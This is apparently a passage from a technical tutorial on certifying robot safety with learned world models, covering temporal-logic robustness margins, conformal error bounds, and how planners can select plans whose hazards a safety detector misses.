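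A safety engineer with a fixed formula can still use one part of the method to find wrong labels. The agent always receives the true outcome of an episode, for instance from a human supervisor. After each episode, the program computes a score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward machine assigned to that outcome. If a run ended in a crash, the score is 4.6 when the machine gave "crashed" a probability of 0.01, and 0.01 when it gave a probability of 0.99. When the average score gets too high, the program learns a new reward machine. The engineer would keep the formula and check the labels instead. Any run that is known to have ended in a collision, but that the automaton classifies as safe, contains at least one wrong label, and the engineer can look for it frame by frame.

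## Using signal temporal logic margins to absorb error

A true-or-false label is the same for a robot that clears an obstacle by a millimetre as for one that clears it by a metre. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) illustrates the problem with two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One of them barely satisfies it, and a little noise makes it fail. The paper therefore replaces the label with a number called robustness. Its sign shows whether the signal satisfies the rule, and its size gives an amount of error that would not change that result.

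### From labels to numbers

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a version of temporal logic for real-valued signals. As Manganaris and colleagues define it, each atomic proposition compares a function of the state with a threshold, μ(x) ≥ c, and each temporal operator has a time window. For example, ◇[0,5] φ means that φ holds at some point in the next 5 seconds. Robustness follows the structure of the formula:

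| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ c | μ(x) − c |
| not φ | minus the value of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ | the lowest value of φ in the window |
| eventually φ | the highest value of φ in the window |
| φ until ψ | for each moment in the window, take the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before then; the result is the highest of these |

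Fainekos and Pappas use a closely related logic in which a proposition stands for a set of states. The proposition's value is the distance from the current state to the edge of that set, made negative if the state is outside. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) calls this spatial robustness and credits it to Fainekos and Pappas and to Donzé and Maler (2010).

A positive value means the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value means it doesn't. A value of zero doesn't generally determine whether the formula is satisfied, because the state is then on the boundary of a set that may or may not include its boundary.

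### How predicate errors reach the formula

Suppose a monitor works from estimated predicate values, and each estimate is within e of the true value at every time. The robustness it calculates is then also within e of the true robustness. The proof starts with the predicates, where this holds by assumption, and works up through the operators:

- "Not" reverses the sign of both the estimate and the true value, so the difference between them stays the same size.
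- For a minimum, let the estimates be a₁, a₂, … and the true values b₁, b₂, …, and let bⱼ be the smallest true value. Then min a ≤ aⱼ ≤ bⱼ + e = min b + e. Exchanging a and b gives min b ≤ min a + e, so the two minima differ by at most e.
- A maximum is minus the minimum of the negated values, so the same bound holds.
- The temporal operators only take minima and maxima of values that are already within e.

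Unlike the per-step miss probabilities in earlier sections, these errors don't add up over a long run or a complicated formula. But the bound e has to hold at every step, which is harder to ensure over a longer run.

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous signals. If the estimated state always stays within r of the true state, and no predicate changes by more than L per unit of distance, then e is at most L·r.

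The bound e must limit the difference between each estimate and the true physical value. For an estimate computed from a predicted latent state, e must therefore cover the fiber defect as well as the prediction error.

### A worked run

A robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle and must at some point come within 0.3 metres of a goal:

□(obstacle distance ≥ 0.5) ∧ ◇(goal distance ≤ 0.3)

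A world model predicts six steps, with distances in metres:

| Step | Obstacle distance | Obstacle value | Goal distance | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The robustness of the "always" half is the lowest obstacle value, 0.2, and the robustness of the "eventually" half is the highest goal value, also 0.2. The robustness of the whole formula is the minimum of the two, which is also 0.2.

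If every distance is accurate to within 0.15 metres, the true robustness is at least 0.05, so the real run satisfies the formula. If the distances are accurate only to within 0.25 metres, the true robustness could be as low as −0.05, because the robot could have been anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95 metres from the obstacle at step 4. The engineer then can't tell whether the real run satisfies the formula, and needs a better estimate or a safer plan.

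### Tightening the formula

A single bound e has to cover the worst error of any predicate at any step. An engineer who knows the errors separately can instead build each one into its own threshold. If the obstacle distance can be wrong by e₁ and the goal distance by e₂, the tightened formula is:

□(obstacle distance ≥ 0.5 + e₁) ∧ ◇(goal distance ≤ 0.3 − e₂)

If the estimated run satisfies this formula, the real run satisfies the original one. The method is the same as raising a barrier's threshold by its error margin. Nath and colleagues' calibrated tubes do much the same for a constraint that must hold throughout a plan.

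Separate error bounds don't help in the worked run, because both halves of the formula have the same margin. They can help if the robot only has to come within 0.5 metres of the goal, which raises the goal margin to 0.4. If the obstacle error is at most 0.15 metres and the goal error at most 0.3, a single bound must be 0.3. That exceeds the overall robustness of 0.2, so the formula is undecided. Separate bounds tighten the thresholds to 0.65 metres for the obstacle and 0.2 metres for the goal. The run meets both, so the formula is certified.

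The bounds can also vary over time, which suits a world model whose predictions get worse with each step. If the bound on obstacle error grows by 0.04 metres per step, it reaches 0.24 metres at step 6. That is more than the lowest obstacle margin, but the lowest margin occurs at step 4, when the error is at most 0.16 metres. The margins at the other steps are also large enough to absorb the error.

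Tightening can make a formula impossible to satisfy. A goal error of 0.35 metres lowers the original goal threshold from 0.3 metres to −0.05 metres, and a distance can't be negative. This sensor could never confirm that the robot had come within 0.3 metres of the goal, however well the robot drove.

A negated predicate needs the opposite adjustment, so the engineer must first move every "not" inwards, as before. If a proposition such as "in the loading bay" appears both with and without "not", the robot must be at least e inside the edge to count as in the bay and at least e outside it to count as out. Positions closer to the edge satisfy neither form, like a mixed cell labelled "unknown".

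### When robustness understates the margin

Robustness can be smaller than the error a run could withstand. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal can tolerate an error of just under 2. But 0 is only 1 away from the nearest edge of each range, so the robustness is 1.

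In a more extreme case, the formula requires the signal to be either at least 0 or at most 0 at every time. Every signal satisfies this formula, but its robustness is 0 if the signal ever equals 0. The three-valued method in the last section had the same problem with "inside the bay or outside it".

Robustness can understate the true margin when a formula uses "or", "eventually" or "until". Fainekos and Pappas prove that the two are equal if the signal satisfies the formula and the formula uses only "and" and "always", with any "not" applied to single predicates. Robustness therefore gives the full margin for a signal that satisfies a rule such as "never come within 0.5 metres".

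### Getting the error bound from recorded runs

For most learned models, nobody knows a firm limit on the prediction error. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, estimate one from recorded runs, so that it holds with a chosen probability 1 − δ. Their direct method calibrates the error in the robustness itself:

- For each of n calibration runs, predict the rest of the run from the same point in time.
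- Calculate the score, which is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness. A positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic.
- Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let C be the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
- In a new run, certify the formula if the predicted robustness is greater than C.

By the conformal lemma, the true robustness of a new run is at least the predicted value minus C with probability at least 1 − δ.

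Their indirect method calibrates the predicted states instead. It finds an error radius for each future step, allowing each of the H steps a failure probability of δ/H, and gives each predicate its worst value within that radius. This effectively tightens the formula separately at each step. The method also shows which predicate might fail and when, which could help a robot change its plan.

They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. The formula required the aircraft to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. They drew the starting conditions at random and trained a recurrent network on 1,520 runs to predict the altitude from its past values. They used 5,680 further runs for calibration and 100 for testing, with δ = 0.05.

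With the direct method, the robustness error was at most C in 96 of the 100 test runs, close to the 95 per cent target. No run that either method certified later violated the formula, though the same would be true of a monitor that never certified anything.

The indirect method gave more cautious estimates, probably because its δ/H of 0.00025 is so small. At that level, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs, whereas the direct method needs 19. Even with 5,680 runs, the rank rounds up to 5,680, so the radius at every step was the largest error in the calibration data.

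The indirect method also needs care when a predicate involves two uncertain positions. Lindemann and colleagues say that the distance between two points changes by at most 1 per unit of state error, which is true if only one of the points is uncertain. Suppose two robots have each moved 0.1 metres further towards the other than predicted. The Euclidean error in their combined state is about 0.14 metres, but the distance between them is wrong by 0.2 metres.

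In a second test, a simulated car had to stay near the centre of its lane through a long bend. Lindemann and colleagues used only the direct method, because they had just 200 calibration runs for each of two controllers. For each controller, the error was within the bound in 95 of 100 test runs. One run under the controller trained by imitation passed the check and then broke the formula, which a 5 per cent failure probability allows.

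As with the rice-pouring filter, the guarantee does not limit the failure rate among the runs that the monitor certifies. With δ = 0.05, if the monitor certifies only a tenth of runs, up to half of those could fail.

Both tests used physical variables such as altitude, but the direct method should also work for a latent world model. An engineer would encode the first frames of each calibration run, predict forward, read the distances from the predicted latent states, and compare the resulting robustness with the true value from a simulator or an extra sensor. The score includes the errors from every step between the camera input and the formula's evaluation, so the engineer doesn't need a separate bound on the fiber defect. However, the method can fail to account for a hidden hazard that causes large errors in fewer than 5 per cent of runs.

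### When conditions change

The calibration runs must come from the same conditions as the new ones, but *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) relaxes this requirement. The engineer assumes a limit on how far the distribution of runs may shift and enlarges the error bounds to match. For example, if the shift can change the probability of any event by at most 0.03, calibrating with δ = 0.02 keeps the failure probability at or below 0.05. The direct method then needs at least 49 runs instead of 19. The 0.03 is hard to justify, since nobody has data from conditions that the robot has not met yet.

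*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses these bounds to supervise a learned controller, triggering a safety override when the lowest robustness of any trajectory within the bounds is negative. The paper calls a negative value a sign of an imminent violation, which is probably too strong. A negative value means only that a violation is possible within the error bounds, so some overrides will be false alarms.

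### Predicates that hold with some probability

Some errors, such as normally distributed error in a distance estimate, have no upper limit, so no finite e covers every case. A probabilistic predicate instead requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Work on probabilistic versions of STL goes back to at least 2016, according to the references in *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022). Tiger and Heintz (2020) apply temporal-logic reasoning to stochastic signals.

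Suppose every distance in the worked run has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. At step 4, the obstacle margin of 0.2 metres is two standard deviations, so the robot is too close with probability 2.3 per cent. Adding the much smaller probabilities at the other steps gives at most 2.4 per cent for the whole run. The robot misses the goal only if it is too far away at every step, and it is too far away at step 6 with probability 2.3 per cent, so it misses the goal with at most that probability. The chance of breaking the formula is therefore at most 4.7 per cent, which meets a limit of 5 per cent but not one of 1 per cent.

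### Mixed units and missing distances

Robustness compares the values of different predicates, which makes little sense if they have different units. Suppose a robot must stay 0.5 metres from an obstacle and keep its wax below 72°C, and its lowest margins are 0.2 metres and 5 degrees. The robustness is 0.2, the obstacle margin. If the engineer records distances in centimetres, the obstacle margin becomes 20 and the robustness becomes 5, the wax margin. The size of the robustness, though not its sign, therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

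Dividing each value by its own error bound removes the units. With bounds of 0.15 metres and 2 degrees, the margins become 1.33 and 2.5, so the robustness is 1.33. Each scaled value is wrong by at most 1, so any robustness above 1 guarantees that the formula holds. Tightening each threshold separately gives the same result.

A margin for spilling is harder to define because a spill has no natural distance. One could count the grains outside the bottle, but the count stays at zero until the rice starts to fall, when it is too late. The bottle's tilt gives an earlier warning, but the angle at which rice spills depends on how full the bottle is.

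Kim and colleagues put a threshold on the highest predicted spill probability, which amounts to an "always" formula whose value is the threshold minus that probability. With their threshold of 0.24 and a highest probability of 0.05, the value is 0.19. But there is no obvious way to bound the error in this value, because a single run shows only whether the rice spilled, not how likely it was to spill. They avoided the need for such a bound by calibrating the threshold on recorded spills.

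A saturated classifier output is no better, because a misclassification produces an error of nearly 2, which is larger than any margin the classifier can output.

Kapoor and colleagues define robustness using the distance between embeddings, which varies smoothly. In their grasping example, the robustness of "always not grasped" is −0.019 in units of latent distance, so an error of 0.02 would be enough to change the result from violated to satisfied.

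They also offer a conformal threshold for their predicates. For each calibration run, they record the largest distance to the target among the frames where the predicate is true. They then choose a threshold that covers this distance in a new run with probability at least 1 − α, in which case the monitor recognises every true frame in that run.

Whether the conformal threshold is cautious depends on the formula. In the car task, with α = 0.1, it raised recall for reaching a corner from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For "eventually reach the corner", false reports of arrival are the dangerous errors, and they became more common, although Kapoor and colleagues call this setting safety-oriented. High recall is the right aim for "never enter the obstacle zone", but there the threshold lowered recall slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92.

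### Errors in time

The six distances in the worked run also don't cover the time between steps. The goal distance falls by 0.5 metres in the first step, so the robot can move at least that far in one step. If 0.5 metres is its limit and the obstacle doesn't move, the robot could come as close as (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 metres between steps 3 and 4. That would use up the whole margin even if the estimates had no error.

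Fainekos and Pappas handle this by requiring that the signal move no further between samples than its robustness margin. If frames were ten times as frequent and the lowest reading were the same, movement between frames would use only 0.025 metres of the margin. The remaining 0.175 metres would cover an estimation error of 0.15 metres.

A robot can also follow the predicted path at the wrong time. If it waits one step before setting off, its goal distances are 2.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and it still satisfies the formula. But these distances differ from the predicted ones by up to 0.5 metres, so a method based on e would leave the formula undecided.

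Time robustness measures this tolerance directly. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) distinguishes right time robustness, which for a single predicate is how long its truth value stays the same after a given moment, from left time robustness, which is how long it has already been the same. The goal predicate becomes true at step 5, so the robot can arrive one step late, but not two, and still satisfy it at step 6.

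Neither kind of robustness covers both errors at once. The run in the worked example can withstand a distance error of 0.15 metres or a delay of one step. If both occur, the robot's true distance from the goal at step 6 could be 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 metres, and it would fail to reach the goal in time.

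## When a planner seeks out the detector's mistakes

The error rates measured so far come from recorded states and runs, but a planner creates new ones. It compares many possible plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward among those the detector accepts. If unsafe plans tend to earn more reward, this selection favours plans whose hazards the detector missed, even though the planner has no information about where the detector is wrong.

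### How selection multiplies a small miss rate

Suppose 10 per cent of a planner's candidate plans are hazards, and the detector accepts 2 per cent of the hazards and 85 per cent of the safe plans. Accepted hazards then make up 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 of all candidates, and accepted safe plans make up 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Hazards are therefore 0.002/(0.002 + 0.765), or about 0.26 per cent, of the accepted plans. A planner that picked an accepted plan at random would choose a hazard about once in 380 decisions.

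Now let the planner draw 300 independent candidates and take the accepted one with the highest reward. Suppose also that hazards are shortcuts, such as squeezing past a pallet, and always score higher than safe plans. The planner then chooses a hazard whenever the detector accepts at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.002)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

The detector still misses only 2 per cent of hazards, but an average search contains 30 hazards, and the detector has to catch every one.

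The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance that the chosen plan is a hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 30 candidates | 6% |
| 3,000 candidates | 99.8% |
| Reward unrelated to safety | 0.26% |
| One hazard in ten is a shortcut, and the rest score like safe plans | 6% |
| The detector misses every hazard in 2% of situations and none in the others | 2% |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because in those situations the planner will choose a hazard almost every time. Real detectors probably fall between the first and last rows, since their mistakes tend to recur across similar plans. Many planners also search in rounds, sampling new candidates near the best ones from the previous round. Once a hazardous plan that the detector missed ranks among the best, later rounds will contain more plans like it.

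To get the original 45 per cent down to 2 per cent, the detector's miss rate would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent. Conformal calibration at that level needs roughly 1,500 recorded hazards instead of 49.

### Why the calibration bound no longer applies

The conformal lemma assumes that a new hazard's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. A hazard in the chosen plan doesn't meet this condition, even if each candidate hazard does. The planner chooses only among accepted plans, so every hazard it carries out scores below the threshold, whereas only 2 per cent of hazards would if the condition held.

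Exchangeability can fail even if the planner never uses the detector's output. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters on random actions, then used them to check each action after a planner had chosen it by searching 300 samples for a route to the goal. A ball heading for a goal may take corners faster than one pushed at random, so the planner's hazards need not resemble the calibration hazards. Mootz and colleagues have left it to future work to extend the bound to planned actions. Their reported collision rates are per episode of up to 60 actions, so they don't show whether the 2 per cent limit on accepted hazards still held.

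Selection undermines guarantees about averages but not guarantees that hold in every case. If a perception contract covers every output, or a cell's label is right for every state in it, the planner can't find an exception. But the probability v that a run visits a mislabelled state is an average over one policy's runs. If an engineer uses a model checker to find the best policy rather than to check an existing one, the search can favour policies that exploit wrong labels, so the engineer has to estimate v again for the policy it returns.

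### Wrong labels and impossible states

An unsafe plan can pass the detector for two reasons. The world model may correctly predict a dangerous state that the detector labels safe, or it may predict a harmless state that the plan can't lead to, which the detector correctly labels safe. To find out which happened, an engineer can run the plan in a simulator, encode the actual outcome and apply the detector to it. If the detector labels that outcome safe too, the label is wrong; otherwise, the prediction was wrong.

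The traffic-light agent reversed through the junction, and the vehicle controller stayed inside the hot region. Both had ended up in states where the labels were wrong.

SafeDreamer was an early system whose planner searched directly against a learned safety label. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a cost predictor to DreamerV3, which estimates from a latent state how much safety cost the agent incurs there, for example by hitting an obstacle. The planner repeats these steps:

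- It samples action sequences, some from a normal distribution and some from a policy trained only for reward.
- It rolls each sequence forward in the world model and adds up the predicted costs.
- If enough sequences are below the cost limit, it ranks those by predicted reward. Otherwise it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first.
- It fits the distribution to the top-ranked sequences and samples again.

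This process repeats the selection in the earlier example over several rounds, with more shortcuts available. The agents still incurred almost no safety penalties in simulated navigation tasks with camera input. One version, which trains a policy inside the world model instead of searching at each step, earned about as much reward as earlier world-model methods while incurring 94 per cent less in safety penalties.

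A likely reason is that the world model and cost predictor kept learning from the agent's own experience. Whenever the planner exploited a mistake, the simulator recorded the collision with its correct cost, and later training could include it. The agents could make such mistakes throughout 2 million training steps, which would not be feasible on a real robot. Accurate predictions alone weren't enough. A comparison planner that used the true simulator as its model still struggled with moving obstacles, because it looked only a short way ahead and had no estimate of later costs.

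Most recordings contain only the actions that somebody took. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* (2026) tests the alternatives with a benchmark built in the driving simulator MetaDrive. For each recorded state, the benchmark lists waypoints and speeds that a planner could have chosen and records what happens shortly after each. Models trained only on positive examples could reach a very low validation loss and still classify many unsafe alternatives as safe. Adding training terms that penalise violations of symbolic safety rules substantially reduced these errors.

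The benchmark scores the model's final safety decision, so a false safe could come from a wrong label or a wrong prediction. An average over all candidates would hide the selection effect, so it would be useful to also report how often the highest-reward accepted candidate in each state is unsafe.

### How a world model imagines its way out of danger

World models trained on ordinary driving provide the clearest evidence of impossible predictions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses 100 recordings that end in a crash involving the camera car. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, received the image from half a second before impact and the path the car really took. Human reviewers found a collision in only 9 per cent of Vista's videos and 12 per cent of GEM's. Often the generated car slowed or stopped instead of following its given path, or the gap to the other vehicle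 stopped closing. In some videos the other vehicle vanished.

The paper attributes this to the training data, in which dangerous situations almost always end safely. Even a perfect collision detector would label these videos safe, because nothing in them collides.

Such errors affected decisions even when the planner had only two plans to choose from. In six trials, a research van approached a pedestrian dummy on a cart, and a program compared the predicted results of driving on and braking. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the program chose to brake at 30 per cent of decision points when it used Vista, and at all of them when it used a new model trained on crash videos as well as ordinary driving.

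A latent safety filter can also select for the model's mistakes. Its value function scores each state by the action that looks safest, which is often the one whose safety the model overestimates most. Suppose a robot can't avoid failure, and each of its 10 actions leads to a state with a true value of −0.1. If each estimate is wrong by +0.2 or −0.2 with equal chance, independently of the others, the probability that at least one action looks safe is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. The filter then classifies the state as safe and recommends an action that looks safe.

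Seo and colleagues found this kind of error in a simulation where an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The ordinary latent filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and proposed unsafe ones as its fallback.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its false predictions were concentrated where the training data were sparse. They describe three kinds:

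- The encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. A new maze, for example, may acquire the walls of a maze from the training data.
- The prediction looks plausible but ignores the action.
- After several steps, the prediction becomes physically impossible, as when the ball in the video game Pong jumps back into play after a point.

They also tested three warning signals that need no labels: how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it, how much the prediction shifts while the network refines it, and how much repeated predictions disagree. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the prediction error. This correlation is strong, but the sequences came from recorded behaviour. A planner that rejected plans with a high warning signal would still choose among the rest, which could include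 false predictions with a low signal.

A model can also be wrong without showing high uncertainty. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual inside a slippery region, which none of the 1,500 training runs had included. Disagreement between several prediction networks barely changed when the car entered the region, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. The networks had learned from the same runs, so they all made much the same wrong prediction. Another filter, which compared the value function with its own training target, also failed because both numbers depended on the same faulty world model.

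Hansen and Wang's explanation arguably covers this case, since the training data lacked the slippery region. But the disagreement between the networks did not reveal this gap.

### What the countermeasures have been tested against

A countermeasure that works on recorded actions may fail against a search, so it matters how each test chose the actions:

| Countermeasure | What chose the actions | Did the choice depend on the safety score? |
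|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty (Seo and colleagues) | A task policy trained beforehand, with a learned fallback | Only in the fallback |
| Adaptive conformal method (Cao and Bansal) | A fixed task policy or replayed recordings, with a learned fallback | Only in the fallback |
| Training on the planner's own experience (Huang and colleagues) | A search over action sequences, or a policy trained in the world model | Yes |
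| Data from unreliable regions (Hansen and Wang) | A search for high reward | No, the test had no safety detector |
| Separate safety encoder (Mootz and colleagues) | A search for a route to the goal | No, the filter checked actions afterwards |

Only Huang and colleagues let a planner search directly against the learned safety score, and they retrained the predictor as it searched. It is still unknown whether a fixed detector with any of the other protections would withstand such a search.

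### Penalising uncertainty

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, replaces the margin ℓ(z) with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}. Here u is the disagreement between the prediction networks, ε is its calibrated limit and κ is a positive scaling constant. The fallback policy therefore learns to avoid transitions with u above ε. These are the results for the block task from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
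|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| General pessimism about unfamiliar actions (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it overrode more than a third of the actions. Its uncertainty measure subtracts randomness in the task that more data would not remove, which a cruder measure includes. COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty. It intervened most often but did not reduce failures compared with using no filter.

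The limit ε also needs careful calibration. In a simulated car task, the filter detected 95 per cent of unsafe states with the calibrated limit, but only 43 per cent when Seo and colleagues raised the limit by 0.3. An uncertainty penalty misses cases like the slippery region.

### Adapting to observed error

After each action, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the model's error directly, as the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the new observation. It uses adaptive conformal inference to turn recent distances into a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds.

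The radius is the 1 − α_t quantile of past errors, where α_t changes at every step. With the settings used, α_t falls by 0.04 when an error exceeds the radius and rises by 0.01 when it doesn't. A lower α_t makes the next radius larger. The two changes balance if errors exceed the radius in one step out of five. In the slippery region, the error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

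They also replayed recorded throws on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 480 runs across four filters. When the world model received observations 10 steps late, their method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best alternative. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but that is still fast enough for the arm, which runs at 15 steps a second.

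Their theorem gives weak support. For the settings in their simulated arm task, it guarantees with at least 95 per cent probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T of a run's T steps, which is 47 per cent for a run of 100 steps. The theorem limits prediction errors rather than failures, and it assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that this assumption can fail if the calibration runs contain no recoveries by the filter.

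The method is also reactive, because it detects an error only after the robot has acted. It does not protect against a wrong label on a correctly predicted state, because the prediction error is small. The search for the lowest value may find latent states that correspond to nothing physical, and these cause unnecessary interventions.

### Training on what the planner chooses

New data can correct both kinds of mistake if the data cover the states that the planner reaches. Hansen and Wang used their warning signal to decide what to collect. The world model imagined several candidate trajectories, and the agent carried out the one with the highest predicted error. They collected 50 trajectories for each of 10 new tasks, retrained the model and scored a planner that used it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

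| Source of the new data | Planning score |
|---|---|
| No new data | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Trajectories with the highest predicted error | 0.325 |
| An expert policy, or people playing | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Random data seem to have made planning worse, though each score comes from only three episodes per task. The scores measure task performance, so they are indirect evidence about safety. Choosing the plan that the model predicts least well is also a bad idea on a real robot unless someone has limited the harm the robot can do. A safety engineer would also have to label the new states.

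The driving model trained on crash videos can err in the opposite direction, by predicting collisions that do not happen. It predicted the collision in 86 of the 100 crash scenes, but it also predicted one in 8 per cent of 50 collision-free clips from the same collection, compared with 2 per cent for Vista. In the van trials it braked too early at 3 of 30 decision points. It still improved planning overall. In 200 simulated scenes where only one of two proposed plans succeeded, choosing with this model gave an average driving score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for always choosing correctly.

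### Recalibrating for the planner

An engineer can restore the conformal bound for a simple planner by calibrating on whole searches instead of single hazards. For each of n recorded situations, the engineer draws the planner's candidates, simulates them all to find the hazards, and notes the lowest failure score the detector gives any hazard. The engineer then sets the threshold from these n scores in the usual way. By the same lemma, the detector accepts at least one hazard in a new search with probability at most α, so the planner chooses a hazard with at most that probability, whatever the rewards.

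A 2 per cent target requires only 49 situations, but at 300 candidates each, that means simulating 14,700 plans. The threshold will also be strict, because it depends on the hazard that is hardest to detect in each search, so the detector will reject more safe plans.

The argument fails if the planner searches in rounds, because the threshold then affects which candidates it draws. A new threshold can also lead the robot into different situations. In those cases it is better to fix the threshold first, then count the complete system's failures in fresh runs. Any later change to the planner, the reward or the world model requires another test.

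### Giving the detector its own encoder

If the planner and the detector share an encoder, both lack any information missing from the latent state. When the latent state omits the block, for example, the planner proposes a route through the block and the detector accepts it. A separate safety encoder makes such shared mistakes less likely. In the maze, the filter with its own encoder still braked in 57 per cent of the episodes with a reachable goal, and 22 per cent of those episodes ended with the ball stuck short of the goal.

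The separate encoder also makes mistakes of its own, and a planner that searched against its score could find them.
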